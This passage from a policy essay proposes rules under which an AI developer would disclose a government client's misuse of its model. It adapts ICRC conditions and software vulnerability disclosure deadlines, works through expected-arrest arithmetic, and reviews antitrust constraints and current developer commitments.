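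*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the September decision for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The appeals court's reasoning gives them more cause to worry about refusing a term than about publicising a dispute, but a contractor that can't tell which will anger an official has reason to avoid both.

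The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei that the other suppliers never raised such concerns, which made his threat to do without Claude believable. If several of them had asked for the same two limits, Hegseth would have found it much harder to treat the request as one company's hostility.

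## Setting the conditions for disclosure in advance

The ICRC and MSF both allow conditional confidentiality, in which an organisation raises an abuse privately and goes public if the talks fail. Neither sets a deadline for going public. In Myanmar, the ICRC kept quiet for at least a year and a half after it lost proper access to prisons. A developer could set a deadline before it finds any misuse, when it doesn't yet know which client it will embarrass or how much revenue it will lose.

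### Deadlines in computer security

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can tell only the company, which may do nothing, or announce it publicly, which also alerts criminals. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder gives the company time to fix the flaw before making it public.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, publishes what it finds after 90 days even if the company hasn't fixed it. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had previously let companies choose the timing for more than a decade, during which many repairs took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and companies had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Google had extended the deadline in only about ten cases.

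Those figures come from the team that chose the policy, and companies may have become faster for other reasons. But in an independent study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that a company that hadn't yet released a repair was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment once the flaw was public.

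Several details of these rules would suit an AI developer:

- Project Zero gives a company 14 extra days only if it commits to releasing a repair within them.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.
- If the company refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes without waiting for the deadline.
- CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it tries to warn the company first, and it prints the company's reply even if the two disagree.

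The ministry differs from a software company in ways that mostly favour a shorter deadline. A software company usually wants to fix the flaw but needs time. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and to its knowledge they had repaired only 629. The ministry, by contrast, could stop asking for arrest lists immediately. Publishing a software flaw may also help attackers, whereas publishing the ministry's conduct gives nobody a new way to find petitioners.

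However, the developer can't confirm that the ministry hasn't moved its rankings elsewhere, whereas anyone can test a software repair. The ministry could also arrest the finder's colleagues, which a software company can't do.

*Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) proposed a similar reporting system for dangerous AI capabilities, but a developer would need different conditions for disclosing a client's misuse of a model.

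### The ICRC's four conditions, adapted

The ICRC's four conditions for public condemnation concern how serious the violations are, how strong the evidence is, whether private talks have failed and whether condemnation would be in the victims' interest. A developer could adopt all four, but it would have to decide who applies them and how quickly.

The developer should list the uses that meet the gravity condition, such as choosing people for arrest because of lawful speech. The client must also have repeated the use or be likely to repeat it. The developer should judge gravity by harm to basic rights rather than breach of contract. Under a breach test, an official who shares a password would meet the condition, and a client with an "all lawful use" contract might never meet it. The head of the developer's safety team could read the requests and decide within two days whether the condition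 is met.

A developer has direct evidence of misuse when it holds a stored request that it can trace to the client. Two people who had no part in the discovery should confirm within a week who controlled the account and what officials asked for, and should save the records before routine deletion removes them. The developer would also benefit from an outside reviewer. When outside security firms checked 6,376 suspected software flaws for Anthropic, they rejected nearly 6%. A developer that can't read its client's requests would need a specific allegation supported by its own billing and storage records, as Microsoft had in 2025, and it should claim no more than those records show.

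The third condition, that talks have failed, is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can always hold another meeting. The developer should block the rankings and, on the same day, send a written objection to an official senior enough to stop them. The talks succeed if the ministry deletes the lists and accepts some check that it hasn't moved the work elsewhere. If it hasn't done so after four weeks, they have failed. If the developer knows that police are already arresting people on the lists, one week is enough. The board could allow one two-week extension, but only in return for a step that the developer can verify, such as a date for an audit. An outright refusal should end the talks at once. The ICRC's explanation of its own rules also mentions violations that are clearly part of a deliberate policy, which would describe the rankings if the minister had ordered them.

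The condition about the victims' interest needs judgement, so a deadline can't settle it. A small committee that includes outsiders who know the country should consider it during the talks, so that its answer is ready when they end. It could ask local lawyers, without identifying the client, what happened after earlier scandals and whether anyone in the country could use a disclosure. It should not consider the developer's lost revenue. If the committee had to be confident that publicity would help, it would almost never disclose, because the research on naming and shaming is so mixed. It should instead disclose by default, unless it gives written reasons to expect that the petitioners would suffer for it, and should review any decision not to disclose every month.

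### What four weeks of talks would cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ministry's lists would lead to 10 wrongful arrests a week for 52 weeks without intervention, or 520 in total. Private talks take four weeks and have a 30% chance of ending the arrests. Publicity has a 40% chance of ending them immediately. The arrests continue during the talks even if the developer blocks the rankings, because the police are still working through the old lists.

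| Approach | Arithmetic | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publicity | 0.6 × 520 | 312 |
| Talks, then publicity if they fail | 40 + (0.7 × 0.6 × 480) | 242 |
| Talks alone | 40 + (0.7 × 480) | 376 |
| Talks, then publicity with half the chance of success | 40 + (0.7 × 0.8 × 480) | 309 |

"Expected" means the average over many cases like this one. In the second row, police arrest 40 people during the talks, which have a 70% chance of failing. If the talks fail, publicity has a 60% chance of failing too. If both fail, police arrest another 480 people in the remaining 48 weeks.

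Talking first does better than immediate publicity because it gives the developer two chances to succeed and delays publicity only a little. On these numbers, the talks could last about 16 weeks before immediate publicity became the better choice. If the talks last four weeks, even a 6% chance of success would justify trying them.

The result depends much more on how the talks affect the publicity that follows. A warning gives the ministry four weeks to find another supplier, prepare a denial and look for the employee who read its requests. If that cuts the chance that publicity will work from 40% to 20%, talking first leads to 309 arrests, almost no better than going public immediately.

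The second row is also calculated as if publicity were as likely to move a minister who has just refused in private as any other minister, which is probably too optimistic. In the extreme case, every minister who gives way in private would also have given way to publicity. Out of 100 such ministries, 30 would yield in the talks and only ten more to publicity, leaving 60 that carry on. Expected arrests would then be 40 + (0.6 × 480), or 328, which is worse than the 312 from immediate publicity. Talks therefore reduce expected arrests only if they persuade some officials whom publicity would not. Such officials probably exist, because a minister can often give up a practice quietly when being seen to back down would do him too much harm.

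Talks alone rank last in all these versions, but they wouldn't if publicity often made the ministry behave worse. If publicity sometimes doubled the arrests, using it after talks failed would do more harm than good whenever it was more likely to double them than to succeed.

The example counts only arrests. It leaves out the danger to the developer's staff, and the chance that it has accused the wrong client.

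### Why publish the rule, and what might go wrong

If the developer adopts this rule but keeps it secret, it may handle the ministry well but won't deter anyone. An official who knows that a supplier will disclose such lists after four weeks has a reason not to ask for them. Colleagues who dislike the request can also cite the risk of disclosure instead of criticising the minister.

A published rule should also make disclosure look less like a political attack. The US government told a court that Anthropic might disable its model, and objected in part that the company would do so "in its discretion", according to McDowell News' *Pentagon, tech industry at odds*. A rule with listed uses and fixed dates leaves less to the developer's discretion. It would have to apply to everyone, though, because a developer that exposed only foreign ministries would be better off without a rule. Google (2015),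 for example, promised to treat all software companies "strictly equally" and held its own products to the same deadline.

If the developer puts the disclosure rule in the contract, a ministry that signs it can't easily complain later that it was not warned. A written rule may still not satisfy a client like the Pentagon, which objected to limits that were already in writing.

The main danger of setting disclosure conditions in advance is that clients will hide their use or go elsewhere. A ministry could split up its requests, buy access through a contractor, or insist that the developer keep no records. Some clients may demand a contract without those conditions, much as Israel reportedly ruled out suspension of service in Project Nimbus.

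The same invented numbers give a rough idea of how many clients a developer could lose before publishing the rule led to more arrests than promising confidentiality. Suppose ten ministries would misuse its model. If the developer only ever talks to them privately, they make about 3,760 arrests. If it publishes the rule and all ten stay, they make about 2,420. But each ministry that leaves for a supplier that never checks for misuse will make all 520 of its arrests. If four leave, the total is about 3,530, so the rule still helps. If five leave, it is about 3,810, and confidentiality would have been better. Each ministry that the rule deters from making lists at all lowers the total, but nobody knows how many would be deterred and how many would leave.

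Deterrence also depends on whether clients believe the developer will disclose on time, since it will have strong financial reasons to delay. In 2026 the security firm VulnCheck noticed that ten of the software flaws Anthropic had found were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. If a company can miss a deadline when no contract is at stake, a client that pays it millions may well expect it to miss another.

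Anthropic's system for reporting software flaws uses a method that would help. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the finding from the hash, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn.

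A developer could publish a hash of its finding on the day it confirmed the ministry's misuse, along with a deadline for the talks. It should add random text to the finding before hashing it, since otherwise an outsider could work out a short finding by testing the names of likely ministries against the hash. The ministry would stay anonymous, but journalists could see that the deadline had passed and ask about it.

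Project Zero now goes further. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it names the company and product and gives the date when the deadline expires, according to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025). Schneier, a security expert, has mixed feelings about this. It would be a mistake for an AI developer to do the same, because naming the ministry in the first week would remove the threat that makes the talks worth having.

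### Protecting people and correcting mistakes

The developer should never publish the names on the lists or details that would identify the people listed. But those people's lawyers can't prepare a defence if they don't know that the lists exist. Where secrecy and privacy law allow, the developer could brief a trusted legal aid group shortly before publication and let it decide how to warn people.

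Local staff need protection before the first objection goes out, because officials will learn from it that somebody has read their requests. The developer could bring the most exposed employees abroad on some ordinary pretext and send every letter from head office. CERT/CC gives a software company the finder's name and contact details unless the finder asks it not to, but a developer dealing with an interior ministry should always withhold them.

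The sales team shouldn't decide whether to disclose, and probably shouldn't see the file. Google usually keeps Project Zero's unpublished reports from the rest of the company, with a few exceptions, even though Google relies on some of the affected software. A developer could similarly limit the file to its investigators and the committee. At least one outside member of the committee should have a contractual right to tell the public how many cases are past their deadline, so that executives can't hide them.

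The developer should show the client the draft statement a few days before publication and print the client's reply, partly out of fairness and partly because developers make mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. Few of those accounts can have belonged to government ministries, but a developer that gets some of its bans wrong should expect to misjudge a ministry's conduct occasionally too.

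### Disclosing without naming the client

In its first public statement, the developer could leave out the client's name and disclose only what it had found and blocked, and that private talks had failed. Other suppliers would know to check their own accounts, and legislators could ask their ministries if any of them was the client. The ministry would have less reason to retaliate, since retaliating might reveal that it was the client.

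A statement that doesn't name the client is also much weaker, so its chance of success would be lower than the 40% in the example. The petitioners might never realise that it was about them. If the developer has only three government clients, journalists will guess which one it means, and if they guess wrong, an innocent ministry will find it hard to clear itself. The developer might sensibly leave the name out at first and add it after another fixed period if there is good evidence that the arrests are continuing.

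Aggregate reports would reveal even less about each case, but they would show whether the rule was working. Once a year, a developer could publish how many government accounts it reviewed, how many serious cases it confirmed, and how many of those ended in agreement, extension or disclosure. If it confirmed 20 cases and claimed to have settled all 20 privately, outsiders would have good reason to ask how it defined success. A report of no cases would still be useful if it gave the number of accounts reviewed.

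Anthropic's transparency page already gives figures for banned accounts, appeals and child safety reports, but it doesn't count government customers separately.

### If developers act together

A ministry can't escape the rule by changing suppliers if all the good suppliers have the same rule. During the Pentagon dispute, two coalitions that included workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their companies to join Anthropic in refusing the department's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). OpenAI signed its own deal instead.

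Competition law makes a formal agreement risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American law forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts ordinarily condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without considering whether there was a good reason for it. Even if a court did consider the reason, safety might not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused, so their lawyers tend to be cautious.

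Felstead was writing about a joint pause in AI development, which would limit output far more than a disclosure rule would. A joint promise by several developers to disclose serious misuse by government clients probably carries less legal risk, because it would not withhold anything from the market. If they also promised that none of them would serve a ministry that one of them had denounced, a court might well see a group boycott. If the client were the American government, the developers would also be acting together against the government that enforces antitrust law.

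The political climate makes this harder. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused four developers of illegally coordinating an AI slowdown, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Developers have asked Washington for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

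Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

The safest course is for each developer to adopt a rule on its own. Antitrust law is concerned with agreements, and a company doesn't make one by independently deciding to copy a rival's published policy. An outside body could make this easier by drafting a model rule. The Global Network Initiative is an obvious candidate, because its member companies already compare their practices there under antitrust protocols. Developers could also warn each other about methods of misuse without naming clients or discussing prices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an arrangement for sharing information,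 but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how it works.

OpenAI has agreed to join a working group of AI developers and cloud companies that the Pentagon plans to convene. The group may be useful for discussing privacy, but developers can hardly use it to agree on how to disclose any misuse by the Pentagon.

### What developers promise now

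None of the published Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft policies described here commits the company to telling the public about misuse by a government client.

OpenAI has been fairly open about its terms with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety checks and security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the department isn't crossing its red lines, such as the ban on mass domestic surveillance. If so, OpenAI could discover a breach that Anthropic, by its own account of Claude Gov, could not have seen. But OpenAI says only that it "could terminate" the contract over a breach, and that it doesn't expect one. Secrecy law would limit what it could publish about classified work, though it could still commit to telling a congressional committee with the right clearances.

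OpenAI's enforcement against ordinary users mainly stays between the company and the account holder. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* states that the company may tell users its reasons and that users can appeal. The company's threat reports expose some state-linked users, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

Microsoft came closest to such a rule in 2025, when it promised to publish its findings about the Israeli military, but that promise covered a single investigation prompted by the press. In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft promised clearer paths for staff to escalate concerns and said it would report its progress in its annual human rights report. That report would be a natural place for yearly figures on misuse by government clients, but Microsoft hasn't offered any.

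Developers have made firmer promises to report dangerous models than to report misuse by clients. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records Anthropic's commitment to notify the American government if a model needs stronger protections than the company's basic safety level provides. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind "aims to share information" with authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't reduced. Neither commitment would cover the arrest rankings, which a fairly ordinary model could produce.

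The most detailed disclosure deadline that any of these companies has adopted covers flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, or seven days if attackers are already using them, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. If the software's maintainers, many of whom are unpaid volunteers, don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. No published deadline would apply to a ministry that used Claude to choose which petitioners to arrest.
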